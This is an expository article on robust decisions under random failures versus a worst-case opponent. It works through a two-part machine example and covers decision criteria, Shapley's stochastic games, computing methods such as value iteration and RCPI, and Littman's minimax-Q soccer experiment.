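# Robust decisions under random failures and under a worst-case opponent

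## Random failures, opponents and the decision problem

Robust decision-making is the study of how to choose actions that still work when parts of a system fail or conditions change. Engineers face this problem in power grids, aircraft and computer networks, as do people who train programs to steer robots whose motors may seize. A planner can give each failure a probability and look for the plan with the best average result, or assume that an opponent picks the failures to do the most damage and look for the plan with the best guaranteed result. The second approach makes planning a two-player game in which one player gains whatever the other loses.

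A temperature sensor in a chemical plant fails randomly if it breaks by chance, regardless of how much harm follows or what the operators had planned for the day. A saboteur with access to the same sensor waits for the day when the operators depend on it. Chance and the saboteur may each cause exactly one failure a year, but the saboteur's will usually do more harm because he chose the moment. The literature calls such a player, real or imagined, an opponent or adversary.

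Many disruptions fit neither description well. Suppose the plant stands in a climate where nobody has used this sensor before. No opponent causes the sensor's failures. They come from a probability distribution, called the failure law, but the operators do not know it and so cannot tell how often the sensor will break. They can guess the law, collect data until they have a decent estimate, or plan as if an opponent chose the failures. Planning for an opponent is more cautious than the facts require, and the resulting plan can perform worse on average than one designed for the true failure law.

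### Markov decision processes

When planners know the probability distribution of failures, they usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and the probabilities of starting in each state. A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance "machine running" or "machine stopped". In each period the decision-maker takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the system moves to its next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of that move depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

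Rewards arrive over many periods, and the model adds them up using a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t periods away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from there on. Finding the best policy is awkward because an action that pays well now may lead to a state from which nothing good follows. The Bellman equation deals with both concerns at once:

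V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, r is the reward, and the sum runs over all next states. The best value of a state is the best achievable combination of immediate reward and discounted later value. V appears on both sides of the equation, but one can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing that guess with the value it gives on the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

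Grand-Clément also proves that the decision-maker can do as well with a policy that always takes the same action in a given state as with one that uses the whole history or randomizes its actions. The result relies on transition probabilities that do not depend on the policy. If an opponent can adapt to the policy, being predictable may hurt the decision-maker.

### The two-part machine

A small example shows the difference. A machine has two parts, A and B, and exactly one of them faults in each period. The controller can guard only one part per period and must choose it before the fault occurs. She earns 1 if she guards the part that faults and 0 otherwise. The machine keeps running unless A faults while unguarded, which stops it permanently. The discount factor is 0.9.

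Suppose first that A faults with a known probability q in every period, independently of everything else. If the controller always guards A, the machine never stops and she earns 1 with probability q each period. Her value therefore satisfies V = q + 0.9V, which gives V = 10q. If she always guards B, she earns 1 and carries on with probability 1 − q, and loses the machine otherwise. Then V = (1 − q)(1 + 0.9V), or

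V = (1 − q) / (0.1 + 0.9q).

At q = 0.5, guarding A is worth 5 and guarding B is worth 0.91. The two choices earn the same in the current period, so the whole difference comes from the risk of losing the machine.

The Bellman equation for the running machine is V = max{ q + 0.9V, (1 − q)(1 + 0.9V) }. With q = 0.5, substituting V = 5 gives 5 for guarding A and 2.75 for guarding B, so 5 is the solution. Iterating from a guess of 0 gives 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355, and it takes 22 rounds to come within 10% of the solution.

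The two policies are equally good when 9q² + 2q − 1 = 0, at q ≈ 0.24. Below that value, the controller should guard B. At q = 0.25 she should guard A (2.5 against 2.31), even though B faults three times as often.

If a saboteur chooses the faults and knows that the controller always guards A, he breaks B every time and she earns nothing. If he knows that she always guards B, he destroys the machine by breaking A in the first period. Both policies are therefore worth 0 in the worst case. By the theory of zero-sum games, she can guarantee about 2.40 by choosing which part to guard at random, with the right probabilities. When faults are random with q = 0.5, she has no reason to randomise.

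### Choosing when the failure law is unknown

An intermediate case is a machine whose faults are random with a fixed q that the controller does not know. In this example, she has narrowed q down to 0.05, 0.4 or 0.5 but has no idea which is more likely. For this example only, she may also sell the machine at once for a sure payoff of 1. She must commit to a choice now, without a trial run or randomising. Her payoffs are as follows.

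| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Always guard B | 6.55 | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Sell at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the maximin criterion, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, she takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 0.50, 0.91 and 1.00, so she sells. Wald worked with losses and minimised the largest one, which is equivalent. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which Wald called such a solution generally reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

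Under Laplace's criterion, she treats the three cases as equally probable and chooses the option with the best average. Guarding A averages 3.17, guarding B 2.92 and selling 1, so she guards A.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given case is the gap between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded. Guarding A could leave the controller 6.05 short (if q is 0.05), selling 5.55, and guarding B only 4.09, so she guards B. The three criteria therefore lead to three different choices from the same table.

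The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. With equal weights, guarding B scores 3.73, guarding A scores 2.75 and selling scores 1. Putting all the weight on the worst payoff gives the maximin rule.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions, and a correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture. No single probability explains this, because preferring the known urn when betting on black implies that black has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on red implies the same for red. The two chances would then add up to less than one, which is impossible.

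Their explanation is that people hold a whole set C of probability distributions and value each option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This is maxmin expected utility, which makes two assumptions beyond standard ones such as transitivity and continuity. Mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. A lottery between two equally good options must be at least as good as either, since it can serve as a hedge.

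The controller's choice depends on how large C is. If C contains only the equal weighting, she is using Laplace's rule, and if it contains every distribution over the three cases, she is using maximin. If she assumes only that each case has a probability of at least a tenth, the lowest expected payoffs are 1.30 for guarding A, 1.51 for guarding B and 1 for selling, so she guards B.

### Why no criterion meets every demand

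Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied decision criteria axiomatically, by listing properties a sensible criterion should have and checking which criteria have them. Suppes (1955), reviewing the volume *Decision Processes*, in which a version of the study appeared, reported that the rules of Laplace, Wald, Hurwicz and Savage each fail some intuitively desirable property, and that a different subset of the properties singles out each rule. The controller's table is enough to show the failures.

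Laplace's rule depends on how one lists the cases. Splitting "q = 0.05" into "q = 0.05 and the serial number is even" and "q = 0.05 and the serial number is odd" changes nothing about the machine, but there are now four equally weighted cases. Guarding B then averages 3.83 against 2.50 for guarding A, so the controller switches which one it guards.

Under maximin, a payment that she will receive whatever she does can change her choice. If she is promised a bonus of 1 should q turn out to be 0.5, the worst payoff from guarding B rises to 1.30 while the worst from selling stays at 1, so she keeps the machine. A more familiar complaint is that maximin bases the choice on the case with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, treat this as a central objection. They let the range of possible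 payoffs differ from case to case and find that Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin as long as the ranges overlap.

Minimax regret depends on options that the controller will not take. Suppose she is offered a contract that pays 9 if q is 0.5 and nothing otherwise, in exchange for the machine. She turns it down because its largest regret is 6.55. But adding the contract to her options raises the largest regret of guarding B to 8.09, so she switches to guarding A, whose largest regret is 6.05.

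Hurwicz's rule has the same trouble with bonuses as maximin, and it can also rank a coin toss between two equally good options below either option. With equal weights on the best and worst payoffs, (8, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0) both score 4. Tossing a fair coin between them gives expected payoffs of (4, 4, 0), which score 2.

A fifth criterion would also fail, because the demands on it contradict one another. Suppose that the labels of the cases do not matter, that the ranking of two options does not depend on which others are available, and that adding the same bonus to every option in one case does not change their ranking. Then options with payoffs (0, 3) and (1, 2) are equally good, because subtracting 2 from both in the second case leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the same payoffs in a different order. The same holds for any two options with equal totals, because sorting each option's payoffs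 in ascending order, subtracting the smaller entry in each column from both, and repeating these steps eventually reduces both to zeros. If higher payoffs in every case also make an option better, the option with the higher total must win. This is Laplace's rule, which violates the further demand that splitting a case in two should not change the answer, as we have just seen.

Hurwicz kept the demand about split cases and found a different restriction, that only an option's worst and best payoffs can matter. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. Let m be an option's worst payoff and M its best. The options (m, M, M) and (M, m, m) each pay the same in the second and third cases, so those cases can be merged. This leaves (m, M) and (M, m), which are equally good because they differ only in order. Reordering (M, m, m)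 gives (m, m, M), so (m, m, M) is exactly as good as (m, M, M). Any option (m, x, M) lies between those two, so the value of x does not affect how good the option is.

So a controller who claims complete ignorance and accepts these conditions can consider only the best and worst payoffs of each option. She must prefer guarding B to guarding A, because its best payoff is higher (6.55 against 5) and so is its worst (0.91 against 0.50). The payoffs at q = 0.4 don't affect her choice. If she adds the mild-sounding condition that an option which is never worse and sometimes better should be preferred, then she must prefer (m, M, M) to (m, m, M), which contradicts the proof.

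The set of distributions avoids these problems, but the controller must admit that she is not completely ignorant. If she gives "q = 0.05" a probability of at least a tenth, splitting that case by serial number doesn't change that minimum, and an improvement in any case counts because every case has some weight. Bonuses can still change her choice. If she is promised 5 extra when q is 0.05, whatever she does, she switches from guarding B to guarding A, which is then better by 4.25 to 2.01. That seems defensible, because the bonus insures her in the one case where guarding A does badly.

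## What a zero-sum stochastic game is and why it has a value

The controller's guarantee of about 2.40 against a saboteur comes from the theory of zero-sum stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with a second player who gains whatever the first loses. Shapley introduced these games in *Stochastic Games* (1953) and proved that they have a value. Solan and Vieille credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015).

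### The definition

A zero-sum stochastic game has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, a reward r(s, a, b) and transition probabilities P(s, a, b, s′). *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2015) describes each period of play. Both players see the current state s. The controller then picks an action a and the opponent picks an action b, neither knowing the other's choice. The opponent pays the controller r(s, a, b), both see the other's action, and the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, b, s′). The discount factor γ works as before.

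For the machine, the states are "running" and "stopped". The controller's actions are to guard A or guard B, and the opponent's are to break A or break B.

A player's policy may use everything that has happened so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the date, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of them may randomise.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* describes Shapley's original version, in which every period has some chance of ending the game whatever the players do. This keeps the expected totals finite. A constant chance of ending has the same effect as discounting. If an unrelated accident ends the game with probability 0.1 after each period, the controller has probability 0.9^t of collecting a reward t periods away, so her expected total is the same as with γ = 0.9 and no accidents.

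The game has a value v if the controller has a policy that earns at least v in expectation whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that holds her to at most v in expectation whatever she does. It isn't obvious that such a number exists. If the most she could guarantee were 1 and the least he could hold her to were 3, the game would have no value, and we couldn't say what payoff either of them should expect between those bounds.

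### One period

Suppose the machine has only one period left. The controller's payoffs form a matrix:

| | Opponent breaks A | Opponent breaks B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 1 | 0 |
| Guard B | 0 | 1 |

If neither player randomises, the most she can guarantee herself is 0, but the lowest payoff he can hold her to is 1. Mixed strategies, which give each action a probability, close this gap. She earns 1/2 on average whatever he does if she picks a part by tossing a fair coin, and he can hold her average to 1/2 by doing the same.

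John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close the gap in every finite matrix game. If M is the matrix of payoffs, x the controller's mixture over rows and y the opponent's mixture over columns, then

max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy.

This is the minimax theorem. The left side cannot exceed the right side, since she can never guarantee more than he can hold her to. The harder part is to show that the left side is never less than the right.

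One proof fixes any number c. Each of the controller's mixtures gives a list of expected payoffs, one for each action of the opponent, and these lists form a convex set because a mixture of two mixtures is again a mixture. If some list has every entry at least c, she can guarantee c. If none does, a hyperplane separates her lists from all the lists whose entries are at least c. The hyperplane's coefficients cannot be negative, and once scaled to sum to one, they form a mixture for the opponent that holds her below c. So for every c, either she can guarantee c or he can hold her below it, and therefore the most she can guarantee equals the least he can hold her to.

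In a two-by-two game where neither player has a best fixed action, each player randomizes so that the other's two actions have the same expected payoff. If the payoff matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), the value is (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c), which is 1/2 for the matrix above.

### From one period to infinitely many

Shapley's argument turns the endless game into a series of matrix games. Suppose the players have a guess v(s) for what the game will be worth from tomorrow on if tomorrow's state is s. If the controller plays a today and the opponent plays b, she can then expect

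r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s, a, b, s′) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states. These numbers form a matrix for each state s, and by the minimax theorem each matrix has a value. Write Tv for the list of those values, one per state. The rule T that turns one guess into the next is now called the Shapley operator. If the opponent has only one action, the value of each matrix is simply its largest entry, and T reduces to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

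Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, bases the analysis of T on two properties of matrix games. Raising some entries never lowers the value, and adding the same constant to every entry raises the value by exactly that constant. Now take two guesses v and w that differ by at most d in any state. Their averages over tomorrow's states also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. Every entry of a matrix built from v is therefore at most γd above the corresponding entry built from w, and so is its value. The same holds with v and w exchanged, so

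‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖,

where ‖·‖ stands for the largest difference in any state.

If the players apply T repeatedly, the successive changes shrink at least as fast as powers of γ, and the guesses converge to a list v\* with Tv\* = v\*. There is only one such list. If there were two, T would leave both unchanged, and so would not shrink the distance between them as it must.

It remains to show that the players can secure v\*. Let the controller use, in every state, her optimal mixture for the matrix built from v\*. Suppose first that play ends after n periods and that she then receives a final reward of v\*(s) from the opponent, where s is the state they have reached. In the last period, her mixture secures at least the v\* of the current state, because that is the value of the matrix. The same argument applies to each earlier period in turn, so she secures at least v\* from the start. The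 real game has no final reward and continues after period n. After discounting, the final reward and the later rewards are both at most a constant times γ^n in size, so the correction vanishes as n grows. The controller can therefore guarantee at least v\*, and by the same reasoning the opponent can prevent her from getting more.

Both of these policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. The proof allows the opponent to remember past play, wait and change tactics, but he still cannot push the expected payoff below v\* against the controller's stationary policy.

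### The machine as a game

A stopped machine is worth 0. Let v be the value of the running machine and x = 0.9v the discounted value of still having it tomorrow. The machine survives unless A breaks while unguarded, so the matrix is

| | Opponent breaks A | Opponent breaks B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 1 + x | x |
| Guard B | 0 | 1 + x |

The two-by-two formula gives v = (1 + x)²/(2 + x). Substituting x = 0.9v gives 0.09v² + 0.2v − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is v = 10/(1 + √10) ≈ 2.40. Applying T repeatedly from a guess of 0 gives 0.50, 0.86 and 1.13, and each application removes at least a tenth of the remaining error.

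The controller guards A with probability (1 + x)/(2 + x) = 0.76, and the opponent attacks A with probability 1/(2 + x) = 0.24. He rarely attacks A, the vital part, because she guards it so heavily that an attack there usually fails and earns her a point, while an attack on B usually loses her one. When both play this way, the machine has about a 6% chance of stopping in each period.

Other mixtures guarantee her less. If she flips a fair coin, she is guaranteed only 0.91, because he can break A every time. If she guards A nine times in ten, he breaks B every time and she gets 1.

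The next table compares three policies when A faults with a fixed probability q in every period.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.24 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 2.40 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Always guard B | 10.00 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Minimax policy | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The minimax policy earns 2.40 in every column. It would also earn 2.40 if q changed from period to period, or if the opponent chose each fault based on all the earlier ones, because breaking A and breaking B are equally effective against it. This constant payoff is partly a feature of the example. In a game where some of the opponent's actions are mistakes, a minimax policy can earn more than the value when he takes them.

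When the faults follow a fair coin instead of an opponent's choices, always guarding A earns 5.00, and the minimax policy earns less than half of that in exchange for its guarantee. But always guarding A earns nothing if B is the part that always faults, which could happen without an opponent if B is badly made.

The opponent's optimal strategy is the failure law that is worst for a controller who knows it, which statisticians call the least favourable law. A controller who knows q picks the better of the two fixed policies. As q rises, the payoff from guarding A rises and the payoff from guarding B falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 0.24. Both payoffs are then 2.40, which is the value of the game.

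So a saboteur does the most damage to this machine by imitating a random fault with the right frequency. Someone who saw only the record of faults could not tell him from a part A that faults 24% of the time by chance. He gains nothing from his memory or his knowledge of her policy, as long as she plays well.

Planning only for the least favourable law, q = 0.24, gives the controller the amount she can guarantee but not the policy that guarantees it. All three policies in the table earn 2.40 at that point, so a planner who assumes this law has no reason to prefer the minimax policy and might settle on always guarding A, which earns nothing at q = 0. To find the minimax policy, she also has to consider how each policy performs under the other laws.

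### Simultaneous and turn-based games

In the machine game the players choose simultaneously. In a turn-based game, also called a game with perfect information, only one player has a choice in each state, and the other sees the result before moving. Grand-Clément notes that in discounted turn-based games both players have optimal policies that are stationary and never randomise. Randomising doesn't help because Shapley's matrix for each state has either a single column, from which the controller takes the largest entry, or a single row, from which the opponent takes the smallest.

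The value of the machine game depends heavily on the order of moves. If the saboteur sees which part has a guard before he acts, he breaks the other one. When she guards B, he breaks A and the machine is gone. When she guards A, he breaks B, which earns her nothing but leaves the machine running. Her value then satisfies v = max(0.9v, 0), so v = 0. If instead a warning light shows her which part is about to fault, she guards that part every time, and v = 1 + 0.9v gives v = 10. The value of the simultaneous game, 2.40, lies between these two values.

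Two choices made hours apart still count as simultaneous if neither player learns of the other's before acting. The saboteur may know that the controller guards A with probability 0.76, as long as he doesn't know what she has drawn for today. She could also draw up a random rota for the whole year in advance and keep it secret, which by a theorem of Harold Kuhn would serve her just as well as drawing afresh each day. If the saboteur gets hold of the rota, her guarantee falls from 2.40 to 0.

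None of this matters for strictly random failures. Publishing the rota has no effect on a bearing that wears out by chance, so the controller loses nothing by it. The controller needs secrecy only when the failure is modelled as an opponent who could see the rota and exploit it.

### Long-run averages

An operator who expects to run a plant for decades may care about the average payoff per period and hardly discount at all. Let λ = 1 − γ be the discount rate. Multiplying a discounted total by λ turns it into a weighted average of the payoffs per period, and a smaller λ means a more patient controller.

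For the machine, the same calculation with any λ gives v = 1/(λ + √λ). The next table compares this value with the payoff from always guarding A when a fair coin determines the faults.

| Discount factor | Fair coin, total | Opponent, total | Fair coin, per period | Opponent, per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 99.0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

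In this example, patience widens the gap between random failures and a worst-case opponent. A patient opponent can break A with a tiny fixed probability ε. If the controller always guards A, she earns only ε per period, and if she keeps going back to B, she eventually loses the machine. Her long-run average therefore cannot stay above ε, and he can make ε as small as he likes.

The machine is still an easy case because the controller has nothing left to protect. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, is harder. In each period the controller either continues or stops, while the opponent plays left or right. As long as she continues, she earns 1 when he plays right and 0 when he plays left. If she stops when he plays left, she earns 1 in that period and every later one. If she stops when he plays right, she earns 0 in all of those periods.

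For any discount rate λ, the Big Match has a value of 1/2 per period, and her optimal policy is to stop with probability λ/(1 + λ) each period. This probability approaches 0 as λ does, so the limit of her optimal policies is never to stop. That is about the worst policy she could have, because the opponent then plays left forever and she earns nothing.

Renault points out that no stationary or Markov policy guarantees her a positive long-run average. If she uses a stationary policy that stops with the same positive probability every time, he plays right until she stops. A Markov policy fixes her stopping probability for each date in advance. If these probabilities make her certain to stop eventually, he again plays right throughout. Otherwise, there is a date after which she is very unlikely ever to stop, and he plays right until that date and left from then on.

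Blackwell and Ferguson solved the problem in 1968 with a policy that keeps score. Renault's version starts the score k at a whole number M, adds one each time the opponent plays right and subtracts one each time he plays left. The controller stops with probability 1/(k + 1)². She therefore rarely risks stopping while her payoffs are high, and risks it more often when he has been playing left, which is when stopping is likely to give her a good payoff.

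If a game that is still running counts as 1/2, the policy secures k/(2(k + 1)) at score k. For example, at k = 9 it secures 0.45 and stops with probability 1/100. If the opponent plays left, she has a 1% chance of getting 1 and a 99% chance of moving to k = 8, where she secures 8/18, for a total of 0.45. If he plays right, she has a 1% chance of getting 0 and a 99% chance of moving to k = 10, where she secures 10/22, and the total is again 0.45. The policy works because neither move lowers the expected value she secures. Over N periods, starting from 9, her actual average is at least 0.45 − 4.5/N. A larger starting score brings the guarantee closer to 1/2, but only over more periods.

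The policy requires the player to see the opponent's past actions. Renault remarks that if the player cannot see them, the discounted values stay at 1/2, but no single policy achieves close to 1/2 over all long horizons.

Mertens and Neyman proved the general case in *Stochastic games have a value* (1982). In every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, and for any tolerance ε, each player has a policy that secures the long-run value to within ε in every sufficiently long game, without knowing how long it will last. In Renault's account of the proof, the controller always plays the stationary policy that is optimal for her current discount rate λ, but she keeps adjusting λ. After good payoffs she tends to lower it and become more patient, and after poor ones she tends to raise it and focus more on the short run. For this to work, the value must not vary too much as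 λ approaches 0. Bewley and Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that it does not, because for small λ the value can be written as a series in fractional powers of λ. The √λ in the machine's formula is a simple example.

The discount factor is often a guess, and Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, asks what happens when it is slightly wrong. He describes a player's patience by the weights the player gives to successive periods, which never increase and add up to one. He treats two sets of weights as close if they differ only slightly in every period. By this measure, discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9999 are close, since their weights differ by no more than 0.01 in any period.

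They are far apart for a stationary player of the Big Match. A controller who plans for a discount factor of 0.99 stops with probability 0.0099 in each period. If her true discount factor is 0.9999, an opponent who always plays right holds her to about 0.01 per period, when she could have had nearly 0.50. With the score-keeping policy, starting the score at 9, she secures at least 0.40 if the discount factor is 0.99 and at least 0.44 if it is 0.9999.

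Neyman proves that in every finite zero-sum game, for any tolerance, one policy is nearly optimal for all weights that are close enough together, though it may have to depend on the history of play. Markov policies are enough in turn-based games and in games where play keeps returning to the same states whatever the players do. The second class excludes a machine that stops for good. Neyman leaves open the matching question about imprecise transition probabilities, which would cover an imprecise failure law.

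## Computing and learning minimax policies

The operator T that Shapley used to prove that a value exists also gives a way to compute it. Later methods take fewer rounds, and some learn from play without a model of the game. In all of them, both policies change at once, so a step that improves the controller's policy against the opponent's current policy may make it worse against a later one.

### Value iteration

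Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, usually 0, and applies T until the guess settles. It requires a full description of the game, meaning the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Each round needs the value of every state's matrix M of rewards plus discounted guesses, which a linear program finds:

maximise w subject to Σ p(a) M(a, b) ≥ w for every b, with Σ p(a) = 1 and every p(a) ≥ 0.

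Here p is the controller's mixture, the sums run over her actions a, and w is the payoff she secures. One constraint for each of the opponent's actions b is enough, because no mixture of his actions hurts her more than his most harmful single action. For the two-part machine, let x be the discounted value of having it tomorrow and p the probability of guarding A. The constraints are p(1 + x) ≥ w and 1 + x − p ≥ w. The first left-hand side rises with p and the second falls, so the best p makes them equal, which gives p = (1 + x)/(2 + x), as before.

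For the machine, starting from a guess of 0, the fourth round gives 1.35, well short of the answer of 2.40. The error after n rounds is at most 2.40 × 0.9^n, which falls below 0.01 at n = 53. A controller who doesn't know the answer can use the size of the first step, 0.5, to bound the initial error by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which gives 59 rounds. In practice 32 are enough. With γ = 0.99 the first bound rises to 678 rounds, in line with Grand-Clément's remark that the work in most algorithms for discounted MDPs scales with 1/(1 − γ).

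The controller can stop early and use the mixture from the last linear program, but with a weaker guarantee. After four rounds she guards A with probability 0.67, which guarantees her 1.68. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) gives a stopping rule. If another round would change the current guess by at most d in any state, neither player can gain more than 2γd/(1 − γ) by abandoning the policies computed from that guess. For the machine, this bound is 18d.

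### Policy iteration

Value iteration always converges, but it is slow because it solves a linear program in every state to look one period further ahead. Policy iteration makes more use of each program: it computes what the resulting policies would earn if the players followed them forever, and uses that as the next estimate of the value. In an MDP, this improves the policy every time until it is optimal. In a game, however, the controller's earnings from a policy depend on what one assumes about the opponent.

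Hoffman and Karp's 1966 version holds the controller's mixture fixed, which leaves the opponent with an ordinary MDP, and solves that MDP for his most harmful reply. On the machine, the guesses begin 0.91, 1.54 and 1.93, and come within 0.01 of the value in ten rounds. The method always converges, and each guess is a payoff that the current policy guarantees, but every round requires solving a whole MDP.

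Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a version in 1969 that needs less computation. It holds both policies fixed, so evaluating them only requires solving a system of linear equations. The machine's values in the first three rounds are then 1.54, 2.33 and 2.40, the last of which is within 0.01 of the solution. This is Newton's method applied to the equation Tv = v, and it can fail as Newton's method does, by jumping back and forth across the solution.

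In a small example game, the controller either runs a machine or leaves it idle in each period, and an idle machine earns nothing. If she runs it, the opponent either lets her earn 1 and continue the game, or buys the machine for 5, which ends the game. With γ = 0.9, the game is worth 5. She runs the machine and he buys it immediately, because waiting one period would cost him 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

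Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method cycles in this example if its first guess at the machine's value is 0. With no future value at stake, he would rather pay 1 than 5, so she runs the machine and he lets her. Those policies, kept up forever, are worth 10 to her, so the next guess is 10. If the machine is worth 10 tomorrow, leaving it idle keeps an asset worth 9 today, while running it would lead him to buy it for 5, so she leaves it idle. Leaving it idle forever earns 0, so the guess returns to 0 and the cycle repeats. Hoffman and Karp's method avoids this cycle because it lets the opponent change his policy during the evaluation.

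Filar and Tolwinski tried to repair the fast method in 1991 by shortening any step that did not reduce the error enough. Badger and colleagues found a gap in their proof and a three-state game in which the repaired method never finishes. The error has a kink where a player switches actions, and at such a point even very short steps may not reduce it enough. Their own algorithm, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), tries the fast step and checks how much T would change the result. If the fast step has not reduced that change enough, RCPI either corrects the result with rounds of value iteration or discards it and takes an ordinary value iteration step. RCPI therefore always converges, and its worst-case running time is no worse than value iteration's.

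The table compares the methods on the two examples and gives median running times that Badger and colleagues measured on their smaller test games. In the examples, RCPI discards bad steps without trying to correct them.

| | Two-part machine, rounds to within 0.01 | Machine for sale, rounds to the exact value | Test games, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 32 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Hoffman–Karp | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
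| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 3 | never | 0.3 |
| RCPI | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |

The gap widens with problem size. On games with 200 to 1,000 states, the median time was 253 seconds for value iteration and 2.3 seconds for RCPI. On large inventory problems in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set, value iteration took six and a half hours and RCPI took about a minute and a half. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was usually just as fast as RCPI, but it also cycled on an inventory problem, so cycling isn't limited to contrived examples.

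*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) removes the kinks instead of checking for them. It adds a penalty to each matrix game that discourages lopsided mixtures, so the players' mixtures change smoothly with the guess and Newton's method works from any nearby starting point. The penalty starts large and shrinks by a constant factor each round, slowly enough that each solution is a good starting point for the next. Li proves that the policies converge to a minimax pair, and no step requires solving an MDP. The guaranteed speed is modest, though. With two actions per player, γ = 0.9 and an entropy penalty, the error bound falls by about 0.06% per round, compared with 10% for value iteration.

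### Learning without a model

A controller who doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities can't build the matrix M. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a table of estimates that the controller corrects as she plays. Q(s, a, b) is her estimate of what she will earn if she plays a and the opponent plays b in state s, and both play optimally afterwards. After each period she observes his action b, the reward r and the next state s′, and updates

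Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) ← max over p of min over b of Σ p(a) Q(s, a, b).

The learning rate α starts near 1 and declines. The second line is the linear program from value iteration, and the mixture p that solves it becomes her policy in state s. Littman named the method minimax-Q because it differs from ordinary Q-learning only in including the opponent's action b in each estimate and taking the minimum over b. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one estimate Q(s, a) per action and sets V(s) to the largest.

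Suppose the table for the two-part machine starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The controller guards A, and A faults. Q-learning would put the state's value at 0.5. Minimax-Q also raises one entry to 0.5 but leaves the value at 0, because the opponent could have broken B. The value rises to 0.25 only after she has also guarded B in a period when B faulted.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not prove convergence at the time and did so later with Csaba Szepesvári. The controller has to keep trying every action in every state, and the opponent has to cooperate to some extent, since he can keep her away from parts of the game. She then learns little about those parts and may play very badly if she ever reaches them. Littman now prefers the guarantees of a later algorithm called R-Max, which estimates a model and assumes that poorly explored states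 give the maximum reward. This assumption draws the controller towards those states, and her play is near-optimal in all but a polynomial number of steps.

### Littman's soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple version of soccer. Two players occupy squares on a 4 × 5 grid and simultaneously choose to move in one of four directions or stand still. The game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball if he has it, so the best defence is to stand where the attacker wants to go. An attacker who always makes the same move in the same position will never get past a defender who has learned which move to expect.

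Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. With each algorithm, he trained one policy against a random opponent and the other against a second learner using the same algorithm. He then froze each policy and tested it against random play, a hand-written deterministic policy, and a challenger that he trained with Q-learning to beat the frozen policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

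| Test opponent | Minimax-Q, trained on random play | Minimax-Q, trained on itself | Q-learning, trained on random play | Q-learning, trained on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written policy | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Trained challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

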